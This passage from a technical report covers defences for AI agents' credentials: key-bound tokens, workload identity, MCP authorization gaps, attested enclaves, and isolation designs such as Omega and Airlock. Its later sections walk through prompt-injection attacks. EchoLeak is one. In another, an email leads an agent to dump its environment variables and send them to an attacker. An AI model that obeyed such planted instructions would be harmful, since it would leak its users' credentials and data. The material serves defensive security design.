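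| Eight-hour bound token, five-minute nonces | 5 minutes |

These measures do not shorten the compromise itself. Railway took about 26 hours from the first exploit to remove its attacker. In a breach of that length, an eight-hour bearer token could extend the attacker's access to about 34 hours. Binding the token with short-lived nonces would remove nearly all of the extra eight hours.

Signing in advance also affects logins. A GitHub App identifies itself with a signed statement that contains times chosen by the client and no fresh value from GitHub. Even if the app's key is in an HSM, an attacker with root could presumably have the HSM sign statements dated for the coming weeks and exchange them for access tokens later. After a breach, the operator should therefore replace the key pair even if nobody could have extracted the private key.

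### Tokens tied to the attacker's key

An attacker may not need the orchestrator's binding key. Fett and colleagues describe an attacker who runs code in the client and gets the issuer to tie new tokens to the attacker's own key pair. The attacker can then use those tokens on their own machines, with fresh nonces, until the tokens expire, so the exposure again lasts as long as it would with a bearer token.

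DPoP ties a refresh token to the client's key only for public clients, such as phone apps, which have no login of their own. An orchestrator that logs in with a client secret is a confidential client, so its refresh tokens require that secret instead of the key. An attacker who copies both the refresh token and the secret can request access tokens tied to any key they choose until someone revokes either one.

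The orchestrator can log in with a signature from a non-exportable key instead of a client secret. An attacker on the host can still misuse that key, and can sign logins in advance for later use if the issuer doesn't require a fresh value. The issuer can give stronger protection by registering the binding key beforehand and refusing to tie the client's tokens to any other key. Mutual TLS has a similar effect if the client uses it to log in, because the issuer ties the token to the same certificate. The attacker would then need a new certificate to use their own key, so the system that issues certificates must not grant one just because the host requests it.

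### Workload identity and token exchange

A host needs some way to log in to a token issuer or key service, and a stored password for this would be another long-lived secret to steal. With workload identity, the platform that runs the orchestrator, such as a cloud provider, vouches for it instead. The orchestrator can then get access to an outside service by token exchange:

1. The orchestrator asks the platform for a statement of its identity. The platform signs one that names the program and the intended recipient and expires within minutes.
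2. The orchestrator sends the statement to the outside service's token issuer.
3. The issuer checks the platform's signature, the recipient and the expiry time. It then looks for a rule that covers this program, for example one that lets the production orchestrator read a particular database.
4. The issuer returns an access token with the permissions in the rule, perhaps for an hour.

The operator gives the issuer a rule and the platform's public key, neither of which is secret, so the host needs no long-lived password or API key for the service. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes a related goal, "zero standing privilege", in which agents get access only for a specific task and lose it afterwards.

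Statements and tokens left in the records of finished runs soon expire, which greatly limits what an intruder can recover from them. Current runs get much less protection. An intruder with root access can request a statement from the platform as the orchestrator does, and the statement is usually a bearer credential itself. If a statement lasts 10 minutes and an access token lasts an hour, an attacker who copies a new statement just before being removed from the host could exchange it for a token just before it expires, and so keep access for up to 70 minutes after removal.

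The issuer's rules matter as much as token lifetimes. As with a vault's access policy, a rule that covers every user exposes even users whose agents last ran months ago. A rule that accepts too many programs can let in an attacker from another machine. Railway's attacker apparently got temporary cloud credentials through a misconfigured trust setting of this kind.

The best-known standard for workload identity is SPIFFE, which SPIRE implements. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed standards for agents in *AI Identity* and judged this approach the most mature option for authentication. They caution that it shows which program is running, but not what the program will do next. HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used secret store, has supported SPIFFE logins directly since version 1.21, so a host can fetch secrets without storing a Vault password.

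An orchestrator can also exchange a broad token for one with fewer permissions and pass the narrower token to a tool or another agent. Someone who breaks into the tool then gets only the narrower token, but an attacker with root on the orchestrator host can still copy the broad one.

### Support in agent protocols and services

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't yet include DPoP in its main standard. Its *Authorization* (2026), from the July revision, requires clients that use the authorisation scheme to send access tokens as bearer tokens. For servers that run as local programs, it recommends taking credentials from the environment, where root can read them.

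The standard does require each token to name the server that will receive it, and servers must reject tokens meant for other servers. A malicious server therefore can't reuse a token elsewhere, but a thief who copies one from the host can still use it at the intended server. Guidance from Model Context Protocol (2026) warns about tokens stolen from clients' storage and servers' logs.

Model Context Protocol support for DPoP and workload identity is in development. The project's *2026 MCP roadmap* listed proposals for both as still in review. *AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026) dates the workload identity proposal to December 2025 and a newer roadmap to 22 August 2026. That newer document, *MCP roadmap*, includes plans to finish the DPoP specification, encourage its adoption and define a standard way to use workload identity and token exchange. The maintainers acknowledge that existing servers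 rely on "pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens".

MCP has an optional extension that lets background services obtain tokens without a user present, but according to Model Context Protocol it is never active by default. Tessl's documentation for MCP's Go library lists two settings, both off by default, that let a server announce that it requires DPoP or supports certificate-bound tokens. Developers have therefore prepared for bound tokens, but the existence of these settings doesn't mean that many servers use them.

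DPoP proofs include the method and URL of an HTTP request, so they don't fit connections that don't use HTTP. EPOP, an IETF Internet-Draft from July 2026, proposes key-bound tokens for those connections and lists MCP as one of its uses. Otsuka and colleagues note that A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, leaves identity and authorisation decisions to other protocols.

Among general services, banking has gone furthest in adopting tokens tied to keys. FAPI 2.0, a security standard for financial interfaces, requires either DPoP or certificate-bound tokens. Semicolony's *DPoP*, a short reference page, reports that the login providers Auth0 and Okta offer DPoP alongside bearer tokens. But when a customer turns it on, every service that receives the tokens still has to check the proofs.

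According to a figure that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys. These organisations can move to bound tokens only for outside services that accept them. GitHub's app tokens, for example, are bearer tokens, and many other services accept only an API key or password.

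## Releasing secrets only to an attested enclave

Some program has to hold an API key or password in plaintext to use it, but that program can run in an enclave, out of reach of the host's operating system. Attestation lets an outside server check which program started in the enclave before sending it a secret. Together, the two can keep root on the orchestrator host from reading a credential, provided the attacker can't choose which programs the server accepts.

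### How an enclave keeps its memory from the host

AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects a whole virtual machine, shows the main techniques. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how a small separate processor on the chip generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller. Data is in plaintext inside the processor package, and the memory controller encrypts it on its way to the memory chips. The hypervisor never gets the key, so it gets only ciphertext when it reads the enclave's memory. When the virtual machine pauses, the hardware also encrypts its registers, which might contain part of a password.

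Even with encrypted memory, the host's hypervisor controls which physical page lies behind each address the virtual machine uses, so it could swap in an old page, such as one with an outdated list of permitted destinations. To prevent this, SEV-SNP keeps a table that records which virtual machine each 4-kilobyte page is assigned to and the address where it belongs. To swap in a different page, the hypervisor first has to assign that page to the virtual machine in the table, and the hardware then marks it as not yet accepted. The next time the virtual machine reads that address, it gets an error instead of data and should shut down.

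AMD's first version, SEV, encrypted memory but left registers readable. Its successor, SEV-ES, also encrypted registers but couldn't detect swapped pages.

The host can still stop the enclave at any time, observe when it runs, and read anything the enclave puts in the shared memory used for network and disk traffic, so software in the enclave has to encrypt whatever it sends out or stores.

### Platforms and whom they require users to trust

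| Platform | What it isolates | What enforces the isolation | Who vouches for the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one process | The processor | Intel |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | The processor and Intel's TDX module | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The processor and its built-in security processor | AMD |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, called a realm | The processor and a small monitor program | The chip's manufacturer |
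| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A small virtual machine split off from a customer's server | AWS's hypervisor | AWS |

SGX protects a range of memory inside an otherwise untrusted process. The trusted code can be small, but developers must separate it from the rest of the program. The trusted code also has to leave system calls, such as reading a file, to the untrusted operating system, as *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (2023) explains.

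A confidential virtual machine can run existing software unchanged, but its trusted computing base includes a whole operating system. It protects its contents from the machine it runs on, but if the orchestrator runs inside it, an attacker who gains root there can read the orchestrator's credentials as on any other server. The program that uses the credentials needs its own enclave to keep them from that attacker.

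Nitro Enclaves provide this kind of separation within a single rented server. According to Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), the server reserves some of its memory and processors for the enclave, copies the enclave's image into that memory and calls AWS's hypervisor to start it. Root on the server can't read the enclave's memory, although the server still carries all the enclave's network traffic. But AWS owns the infrastructure and the key that signs the attestation evidence, so customers have to trust AWS completely, whereas with SGX in a public cloud they divide their trust between Intel and the cloud provider.

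Arm's design resembles AMD's and Intel's. *CAEC* (2025) compares Arm's page ownership table to the one in AMD's SEV-SNP, and Arm's monitor to Intel's TDX module. In March 2026, *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) still listed Arm's design as unavailable in the cloud.

Cloud providers can also weaken the separation that chipmakers offer. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined confidential virtual machines in public clouds and found that every major provider kept control of critical parts of the trusted software, and that some also intervened in attestation. Providers may have changed their services since then, but a customer who wants protection from the provider should check who supplies the virtual machine's firmware and who verifies the attestation evidence. This matters less to a customer who trusts the provider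 and mainly fears an intruder on their own server.

### The release protocol

A key server outside the orchestrator host stores the secrets and a list of approved measurements. All messages between it and the enclave pass through the host, where an attacker can read, change or repeat them. Products differ in the details, but a secure exchange goes roughly like this:

1. **Enclave to key server:** a request for a challenge. The host sees that an enclave has started, and can block the request.
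2. **Key server to enclave:** a random number *n* that the server will accept only once. The host sees *n*.
3. **Inside the enclave:** the program generates a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*, and gives the hardware *d* = H(*n* ‖ *pk*). The hardware returns signed evidence that contains the measurement *m*, the platform's settings and *d*. The host doesn't see *sk*.
4. **Enclave to key server:** *pk*, the evidence and the names of the secrets it needs. The host can read all of this.
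5. **Inside the key server:** the server verifies the signature and settings, recomputes *d*, and checks that its list allows a program with measurement *m* to have these secrets. The host sees nothing.
6. **Key server to enclave:** Enc(*pk*, *v*), where *v* is the secret. The host sees the ciphertext and its length.
7. **Inside the enclave:** the program decrypts *v* with *sk*. The host sees nothing new.
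8. **Enclave to outside service:** a request containing *v*, over a TLS connection that ends inside the enclave. The host sees the service's address and the timing and size of the traffic.

Each check in the fifth step prevents a particular attack:

| What the key server checks | What an attacker on the host could do without the check |
|---|---|
| Random number | Replay old evidence from an enclave whose private key has since leaked |
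| Public key, as part of *d* | Substitute their own public key and decrypt the secret |
| Measurement | Start an altered program that reveals the secret |
| Debug setting | Start the approved program in debug mode and inspect its memory |
| Firmware version | Use old firmware with a known flaw |
| Signature and certificates | Write false evidence with ordinary software |

The certificate check starts from AMD's root certificate. Asad and colleagues recommend including a copy in the verifying software, because an attacker on the network could substitute a fake one if the verifier downloaded it each time.

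The enclave needs to authenticate the key server too. Otherwise the host could impersonate the server and supply a credential for the attacker's own storage account, and the agent might upload a customer's files there. To send a token safely to a service such as GitHub, the enclave also needs its own list of trusted certificate authorities. If it reads the list from the host, an attacker with root access can add a private authority, impersonate GitHub and receive the token in plaintext.

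#### AWS's key service

AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) can act as the key server for Nitro Enclaves. It checks the evidence against a key's access policy and encrypts its response to the enclave's public key. But according to Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), KMS accepts evidence up to five minutes old and ignores the field for a random number. The evidence also isn't tied to the request it comes with.

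An attacker on the host can therefore attach copied evidence to a different request, such as one to decrypt another ciphertext. They can't read the response, but they can pass it to the enclave, which may then use the wrong secret. Trail of Bits recommends that the enclave open its own TLS connection to KMS and that its image include Amazon's certificate authority.

#### Sending a secret to a running enclave

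A user may also need to send a secret, such as a new API key for their agent, to an enclave that is already running. Gu, Chen and colleagues point out in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) that a valid TLS certificate and valid evidence aren't enough if they belong to different endpoints. An attacker could receive the user's connection, read the API key and forward it to the real enclave, so that everything appears to work.

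If the evidence covers only the service's long-term certificate key, an attacker who has stolen that key can still carry out this attack by using it to authenticate a new connection and passing on genuine evidence for the same key. Gu and colleagues' system, TLSLatch, instead attests a temporary key that the server generates for each connection, and holds back the user's data until the check succeeds.

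### Tinfoil's private secrets

Tinfoil hosts customers' programs in enclaves. It stores its standard secrets itself, and its infrastructure can read them. Tinfoil's *Private secrets* describes an alternative, still in beta at the start of December 2026, in which the customer stores the values and runs the key server. Each time an enclave boots, it goes through these steps:

1. The enclave gets a single-use random number from the customer's key server.
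2. It produces evidence that covers this number and its TLS public key, and adds signed records showing which release of which code repository it is running.
3. It sends these over mutual TLS, using the attested key to authenticate itself.
4. The key server verifies the evidence, checks the release against the customer's policy, and confirms that the connection uses the attested key.
5. It returns the secrets over the same connection, and the enclave gives them to the customer's program as environment variables.

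An attacker who copies the evidence can't use it on another connection without the enclave's private key. The key server's address is in the configuration file, which the measurement covers, so Tinfoil can't redirect an approved release to a different server. If any check fails, the program doesn't start.

The customer's policy lists a repository, a release tag and a domain for each program. Tinfoil requires the repository with the configuration to be public, so anyone could deploy a copy and get valid evidence with the same measurement. The copy would run the approved code, but the person who deployed it could choose its inputs and might use the customer's database through it. The key server therefore also requires a certificate for the customer's domain.

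Tinfoil says only the customer's instance can get this certificate. But the domain in its example belongs to Tinfoil, and the host supplies the authorisation for certificates, so the customer seems to depend on Tinfoil to enforce this. An attacker who controlled Tinfoil's systems might get the secrets released to a second copy of the approved program. They couldn't read the values directly, but they might misuse them through that copy.

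Customers can also set variables for a single instance without publishing a new release, and the measurement apparently doesn't cover these. If a program reads GitHub's address from one of these variables, anyone who can change that variable could make the enclave send the GitHub token to their own server. Anything that determines where a credential goes should be in the measured configuration.

The key server has to be available whenever an enclave boots, though an outage doesn't affect enclaves that are already running. To replace a credential, the customer changes the stored value and updates the instance, which starts a new enclave. The key server logs every request it grants or refuses, so after a breach the customer can see which software releases received which secrets.

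Private secrets are protected from Tinfoil's hosts, but the customer could still expose them. If the customer's orchestrator host can log in to the key server's vault, an attacker with root on that host can read the secrets without going through an enclave.

### Confidential Containers

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that brings enclaves to Kubernetes. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and Confidential Containers runs each pod in its own confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor, other pods and the software that manages the cluster are outside the enclave and untrusted.

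Red Hat, which sells a version of the software, describes how this separates three kinds of administrator. Infrastructure administrators run the physical machines, cluster administrators run Kubernetes, and workload administrators run particular applications. In an ordinary cluster, a cluster administrator can read every application's secrets, and an infrastructure administrator may be able to read them in memory. Confidential Containers lets both do their jobs without being able to read the secrets. An attacker who takes over the host or the cluster's management software gets the same limited access.

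Each workload administrator stores secrets in Trustee, a key server that runs outside the cluster. Kubernetes holds only a reference to each secret. Slides by Ortiz show how the virtual machine gets a secret. It requests a challenge from Trustee, then sends evidence and a temporary public key. Trustee checks the evidence and returns a signed token, which the virtual machine presents when it asks for a particular secret. Trustee encrypts that secret to the temporary public key, so someone who copied the token from the network couldn't read the secret.

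#### Code outside the measurement

The measurement covers the virtual machine's base software but not the containers, which include the application. Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* explains that measuring the containers would slow down each start, because several gigabytes would have to be hashed, and would require a separate virtual machine image for every application. Instead, the workload owner encrypts or signs the containers, and after attestation the base software gets the keys to decrypt or verify them.

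Two different applications can therefore have the same measurement. If Trustee released a GitHub token to any virtual machine with the approved base software, an attacker might run their own container in such a machine and read the token. Trustee can distinguish the applications by their init-data, a set of configuration files that the host supplies at launch. The hardware includes a hash of these files in the evidence, so Trustee can detect changes to them.

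Init-data can also include a policy on what the host may request from the helper program inside the virtual machine. Without a suitable policy, the host could make the helper run a command that prints the secret. Contrast, a related product from Edgeless Systems, uses a coordinator that checks that the hash of a pod's init-data is on a permitted list before issuing the pod a certificate.

#### Risky defaults

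These protections depend on Trustee's settings. Confidential Containers' *Policies* explains that the default policy for releasing secrets requires evidence from a real enclave but does not guarantee what software the enclave runs. An attacker could therefore run their own program on suitable hardware and request the secrets. A stricter built-in policy accepts only software that matches the operator's reference values. Red Hat's version also has a "permissive" profile for development and testing that allows all requests, according to its *Chapter 3. Configure*.

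Whoever holds Trustee's administrator key can change these policies, so the key, like Trustee itself, must be kept off the hosts and clusters that Trustee is meant to guard against.

### What the measurement must cover

The hardware computes the measurement as it loads the enclave. For SEV-SNP, it starts with an initial value *D*₀ and updates it for each page of memory:

*D*ᵢ = H(*D*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(*page*ᵢ) ‖ *info*ᵢ),

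where *info*ᵢ includes the page's address, type and permissions. Changing a single byte of the measured code, or loading the same pages in a different order, gives a different final value.

The measurement doesn't cover software that the virtual machine loads later from a disk or the network. Eisoldt and colleagues note that the initial measurement of an SEV-SNP virtual machine often covers only its firmware. An attacker could then replace the operating system without changing the measurement. Measured direct boot fixes part of this by adding hashes of the kernel, its initial files and its start-up options to the measurement. TDX has separate registers for recording software that loads after launch. If the agent's program is on a disk, the measured software must contain a hash of the disk's contents and refuse to run anything that doesn't match.

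Configuration needs the same protection as code. An attacker could change an unmeasured setting to log request headers or to add their own server to the permitted destinations. The rules on which requests may use a credential also belong in the measured files, unless a server outside the host's control enforces them.

Debug mode lets an operator inspect a running enclave, so key servers must refuse enclaves in debug mode in production. SEV-SNP evidence includes a debug setting that a key server can check, and Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* describes a similar check for its own service. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* explains that every measurement in the evidence is zero when a Nitro enclave runs in debug mode. If a developer adds the all-zero value to an access policy during testing and forgets to remove it, the policy will accept any program in debug mode.

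The person who approves a measurement also needs to know which code produced it. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets identical files. In 2024, Trail of Bits compared three copies each of a start-up program and a driver that AWS includes in Nitro images: one from an AWS server, one from a public AWS repository and one that Trail of Bits built from source. The hashes of all three copies differed. A reviewer who had read only the source therefore couldn't confirm what would run, although the differences are not evidence of tampering.

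### Who may approve a measurement

Suppose the orchestrator host builds the enclave's image and can also edit the key server's list, perhaps because one deployment script does both. An attacker with root on the host can then take four steps:

1. Add a line to the program that sends the host every secret it receives.
2. Build the new image, which has a new measurement *m*′.
3. Add *m*′ to the approved list.
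4. Start the enclave and let it request the secrets.

Every check succeeds because the hardware correctly reports *m*′ and the key server finds it on the list. The enclave then decrypts the secrets and sends them to the attacker. If the list allows this program to fetch any user's credentials, the attacker can also get those from finished runs.

Each secret has a set of approved measurements. The secret is unreadable to an attacker on the host only if no program with an approved measurement reveals it, and the attacker can neither add measurements to the set nor get the secret without attestation.

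The last condition is easy to overlook. Trail of Bits gives an example of an AWS key policy that appears to let only an enclave with a particular measurement decrypt data, but another entry lets any role in the account use the key if the role's own permissions allow it. If the orchestrator's role has that permission, root on its host can call KMS directly and get the plaintext. AWS creates a policy with this kind of account-wide access when a customer doesn't supply one.

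#### Approving a signer

An operator can accept any image signed with a particular key instead of listing each measurement. This makes updates easier, but anyone who can use the key can approve code. In 2024, Trail of Bits found that the official way to sign Nitro images required putting the private key on an AWS server. If that server is the orchestrator host, an attacker with root access can sign an altered image. AWS has since added support for signing through KMS, which prevents theft of the key, but an attacker can still get a signature if the host has permission to request one.

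AWS recommends checking both the enclave image's signing certificate and the role of the server that runs the enclave. The role check keeps out an attacker who runs a signed image on another server with a different role. It doesn't stop an attacker on the orchestrator host, which already has the correct role.

Accepting everything from an official build system has the same weakness. LiteLLM's own system built and signed its malicious October release, so a key server that trusted that system's signature would have accepted it. Tinfoil's customers approve each release separately, which gives them a chance to notice an unexpected one. But their policy identifies a release by its tag, so they must also prevent anyone from publishing different code under an approved tag.

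#### Separating the roles

The orchestrator host must not be able to approve code, or it could approve its own. The host can build and propose images, but someone should review the change, reproduce the build and update the list from another machine. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* separates the roles in a similar way for AI models in enclaves. The model's provider defines the approved measurements, a key-release authority keeps the reference values and audits releases, and the platform operator only runs the cluster.

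A single administrator can still make a mistake or have their login stolen. Containment Chamber's *AWS Setup for Enclave* recommends dividing a master key among several AWS accounts run by different people or teams. Those running each account review new measurements independently, so an attacker would need to compromise several accounts to recover the key.

An operator can also forbid all changes to an AWS key policy. This stops an attacker from approving a new image, but also stops the operator from approving a security fix. Trail of Bits notes that the key's owner can ask AWS Support to restore the default policy, so the rule may not be permanent.

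Tinfoil advises customers to keep approvals for earlier releases while they might need to return to them. But if an old release has a known flaw, an attacker on the host may be able to start it, let it receive the current secrets and exploit the flaw. Operators should remove a release's approval as soon as they discover such a flaw, even if they can then no longer return to that release.

### What attestation leaves unproved

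Attestation identifies the program that started in the enclave, but doesn't show that the program is safe. If an attacker can make the approved code print its environment variables, they can steal the credentials without breaking the enclave. For a similar reason, NEAR AI's confidential mode failed to protect requests.

Attestation evidence becomes less informative as the enclave keeps running, because an attacker who exploits a flaw after launch doesn't change the launch measurement. The key server can't take back a credential it correctly released at boot, so after discovering a flaw, the operator has to stop the affected enclaves and revoke any credentials they held. Attacks on the hardware itself can also break the protection.

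Agents add another difficulty because their behaviour depends on text that arrives after launch. An ordinary program's code mostly determines what it will do with an email, but an agent may follow instructions in the email. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data without any action by the user. Running the same software in an enclave wouldn't have prevented this, since the attack used only what the software normally allowed. The measurement may also not cover the model, because many agents call a model run by another company.

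In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents in a Nitro Enclave along with a measured program that filtered their responses. Each proof included the program's measurement and a hash of the user's request and the response. They altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the evidence in 100 and the response in another 100, and verification detected every change. But one of the filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test. A user could therefore receive a harmful response with a valid proof that the filter had checked it.

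In that experiment, the measurement did not include the agent, because the developer loaded it after launch to keep it private. The researchers warn that such an agent might bypass the filter if it can run commands inside the enclave. A manipulated agent with shell access there could also read a credential from the enclave's environment variables and send it out, even though root on the host can't read it.

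An attacker with root on the host can also misuse the credential without extracting it from the enclave, because the host delivers much of what the enclave receives. Unless the enclave can check that a task came from a user, the attacker can send it a malicious task, such as emailing a customer list to an outside address.

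## How much of the agent to put inside the enclave

An operator can run anything from a single signing function to a whole agent inside an enclave. A larger enclave hides more from the host but contains more software that could leak the credentials. The table compares four choices of what to put inside the enclave for an agent that answers customers' emails and has an access token for the company's mailbox. It assumes that a key server releases the credentials only after attestation. All four choices also depend on the processor and its firmware being secure.

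| In the enclave | What root on the host can read | What a manipulated agent can read | Software that must keep the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the key operation | The agent's data, and any token obtained with the key | The agent's data, and possibly the same tokens | A small signing program |
| The credential broker | The agent's data, including services' responses | The agent's data, including services' responses | The broker, and usually an operating system |
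| The whole agent and its credentials | Encrypted traffic | The agent's data, and probably the credentials | An operating system, the agent, its tools and every package they load |
| Agent and broker in separate enclaves | Encrypted traffic | The agent's data, including services' responses | The broker and its operating system |

### The key operation or the broker

Putting only the key operation inside the enclave works well for private signing keys. The enclave holds the key and returns signatures, much as an HSM does, but the operator writes the enclave's program and can add checks before it signs. The program can be small enough for one person to review all of it. Forough and colleagues consider Intel SGX attractive for credentials and other sensitive parts of an agent. They find it cumbersome for a whole agent, which would need more protected memory than SGX offers and would slow down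 each time it entered or left the enclave.

Microsoft already runs services of this kind in production. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*, a slide deck by its Azure technology chief (Russinovich, 2026), describes a token signing service that runs "100% on confidential computing", a payment service that replaces card numbers with tokens, and a service for passkeys in the Edge browser. An agent's signing key would need much the same protection, although none of these services is an agent.

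The mailbox token would gain nothing from this boundary, because the host would need it for every request.

A broker in the enclave solves that problem by encrypting each request before sending it through the host. It needs much more code than a signing function because it has to parse requests from a possibly hostile agent, check them against a policy and handle TLS. The agent can run unchanged on the host.

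But root on the host can then read every email the agent downloads, and can send the broker requests in the agent's name. This boundary therefore works best when the credential is worth more than the data it retrieves, as with an API key for an AI model. Forough and colleagues similarly find that, for agents in general, the more practical designs protect the most valuable layer rather than enclosing everything.

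### The whole agent: Omega

A company may care as much about protecting its customers' emails as about protecting the mailbox token. To keep both from the host, it has to put the agent and everything else that handles the emails inside the enclave, ideally including the model. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs agents, their orchestrator and a model server in one confidential virtual machine. The paper assumes that the attacker controls the hypervisor and the host's operating system, network and storage, but excludes physical, side-channel and denial-of-service attacks.

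Omega puts many agents in the same confidential virtual machine and separates them with AMD's privilege levels, which let the hardware give different software in one virtual machine different access to each page of memory. Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine would be simpler, but Bodea and colleagues found that one takes about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 per server.

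| Level | Software | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A small monitor | Measures other software as it loads and sets its memory permissions |
| 1 | The platform and the orchestrator | Control storage, the network and the GPU, and check agents' requests |
| 2 | The agents and the model server | Run in separate sandboxes with no direct access to the network |

An agent must send each tool call to the orchestrator, which checks it against the user's rules and then forwards or refuses it. A rule can restrict the tool, the server, the arguments and the number of calls, or require the user to confirm the call. For the email agent, a rule might allow at most ten replies, and only to listed addresses.

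The interface that Bodea and colleagues describe has no function for storing a credential. A developer might therefore put the mailbox token in the agent's code or settings at level 2, where a manipulated agent could read it. It would be better for the orchestrator to add the token at level 1, which the design would allow because the orchestrator handles every tool call.

#### Including the GPU

A confidential virtual machine protects data in the processor's memory, but large models usually run on a GPU, which has its own memory. Omega uses an NVIDIA H100, which has a confidential mode. The virtual machine first checks the GPU's attestation evidence. The two then establish session keys and encrypt all traffic between them, and the GPU rejects requests sent outside this encrypted channel. The virtual machine's evidence includes a hash of the GPU's, so a user can verify both before sending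 data.

Credentials need this protection if they are part of the model's input. If a broker adds the mailbox token after the model has chosen a tool, the token never reaches the GPU, although the emails still do because the model has to process them.

#### Measured costs

Bodea and colleagues tested a prototype on a server with two 96-core AMD processors and one H100. The agents used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to work on tasks from WebArena, a collection of realistic websites for testing agents. For comparison, the researchers also ran each agent in a container, in an ordinary virtual machine and in its own confidential virtual machine.

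| Measurement | Omega's result |
|---|---|
| Time per agent turn | 7% longer than with ordinary virtual machines, 36% longer than with containers |
| Text generated per second | Less than 3% below an ordinary virtual machine |
| Time until the model's first output | 31.3 milliseconds, against 22.7 for an ordinary virtual machine |
| Starting an agent | About 0.1 seconds, against 18 for a separate confidential virtual machine |
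| Checking a tool call against the rules | 39.8 milliseconds |

The containers and ordinary virtual machines used the GPU without its confidential mode, so the differences include the overhead of protecting the GPU. That overhead looks small for a long response and larger for a very short one, because most of the extra delay comes before the first output. The throughput test sent only one request per second, a light load for such a GPU. Forough and colleagues cite separate benchmarks in which confidential mode reduced GPU throughput by 4 to 8%, and by less when the GPU processed more requests together.

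Attestation takes longer than any of these steps. It took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega can save these results and then measure only what has changed, which takes about 0.2 seconds for a task's input and output. The comparison of turn times excludes measurement time.

More importantly, the prototype did not include the privilege levels or the measured boot process, so the tests measured the overhead of a confidential virtual machine and GPU, but not of the barrier between the agents and the orchestrator. Bodea and colleagues timed a switch between levels and back at about 0.01 milliseconds. They estimated from the number of calls an agent makes to Omega that the barrier would add at most 0.03% to a task's running time. That estimate is plausible, but they have not yet shown that the barrier keeps a hostile agent out of the orchestrator.

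Bodea and colleagues tested the rules against five kinds of attack on agents that used a larger model. Between 90 and 100% of the attacks succeeded without the rules and none succeeded with them, although one kind of attack fails only if the user refuses a request for confirmation. They wrote the rules to fit each attack, so an operator who doesn't know the attacks in advance should expect worse results.

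### Agent and secrets in the same enclave

Without an internal barrier like the one in Omega's design, an enclave that holds both the agent and its credentials protects them from the host but doesn't protect the credentials from the agent. The memory controller decrypts data for any program inside the virtual machine, whether a credential vault or a shell the agent started. Only the virtual machine's operating system separates the two, using the same processes, containers and file permissions as on an ordinary server.

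An attacker could then steal the mailbox token without touching the host:

1. The attacker sends the company an email that tells the agent to run a diagnostic command and post the output to a web address.
2. The agent runs the command inside the enclave. The output includes the agent's environment variables, one of which is the token.
3. The agent sends the output to the attacker's server over TLS.
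4. The host forwards the encrypted traffic.

The enclave can make such a theft harder to notice. Monitoring tools like AgentLoupe read an agent's traffic from the kernel just before encryption, but the host's kernel can't do this for a program in an enclave. The operator has to put the monitoring inside the enclave too, where an agent that gains root could switch it off.

Commercial products also put agents and credentials in the same enclave. NEAR AI (2026) announced IronClaw, an agent runtime that runs in enclaves on its cloud. According to the company, IronClaw keeps credentials in an encrypted vault, confines tools to WebAssembly containers and never shows secrets to the model. This should stop the attack above if the vault works as described. But the barriers described are software, so a flaw in the runtime could still give a manipulated agent the credentials. NEAR AI also offers to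 run all of OpenClaw in an enclave.

### Separate enclaves: Airlock

Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, put the agent and its credentials in two confidential virtual machines, using Arm CCA. One contains the agent, its tools and any agents it starts. The other, called the Airlock virtual machine, contains the credentials and a supervisor from OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for confining agents. A request to the mail service goes through these steps:

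1. The agent prepares a request with a fake token and tries to open a connection.
2. A small program in the agent's virtual machine intercepts the attempt and passes it to the supervisor through memory that only the two virtual machines can read.
3. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the user's policy.
4. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor opens its own connection to the mail service and replaces the fake token with the real one.
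5. It passes the response back to the agent.

Root on the host can't read the token because both virtual machines are enclaves. The agent can't read it either, even with root in its own virtual machine, because the hardware and firmware block access to the other virtual machine's memory.

The firmware also lets the agent's virtual machine share memory only with the Airlock virtual machine. Neither the agent nor the host can change this restriction after launch, and the attestation evidence includes it. The agent's network and file requests therefore have to go through the supervisor.

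#### What users have to trust

Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the host and the agent's entire virtual machine, and that the two may work together. Users have to trust the hardware, the firmware and everything in the Airlock virtual machine, including its Linux kernel. They also have to choose the right policy and send the credentials through an authenticated channel. The guarantees don't cover physical attacks, denial of service or misuse of permitted services.

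The trusted computing base no longer includes the agent, its tools or the packages they install, which are the parts most likely to run an attacker's code. Airlock adds 629 lines to Arm's firmware monitor and about 8,800 lines of programs to the Airlock virtual machine. That virtual machine also runs a Linux kernel, which is far larger than either addition, so this is still a lot of software to trust compared with a signing function.

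*AgenTEE*, an earlier system from some of the same researchers (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), instead runs the agent, the model and outside applications in separate confidential virtual machines, so that an application can keep its API keys from the agent. By the researchers' count, Arm's firmware monitor has about 27,000 lines of code, compared with about 300,000 for the hypervisor that users no longer have to trust. On a development board, AgenTEE took less than 5.15% longer than the same programs running as ordinary processes. The Airlock paper notes that AgenTEE's design does not consider malicious agents.

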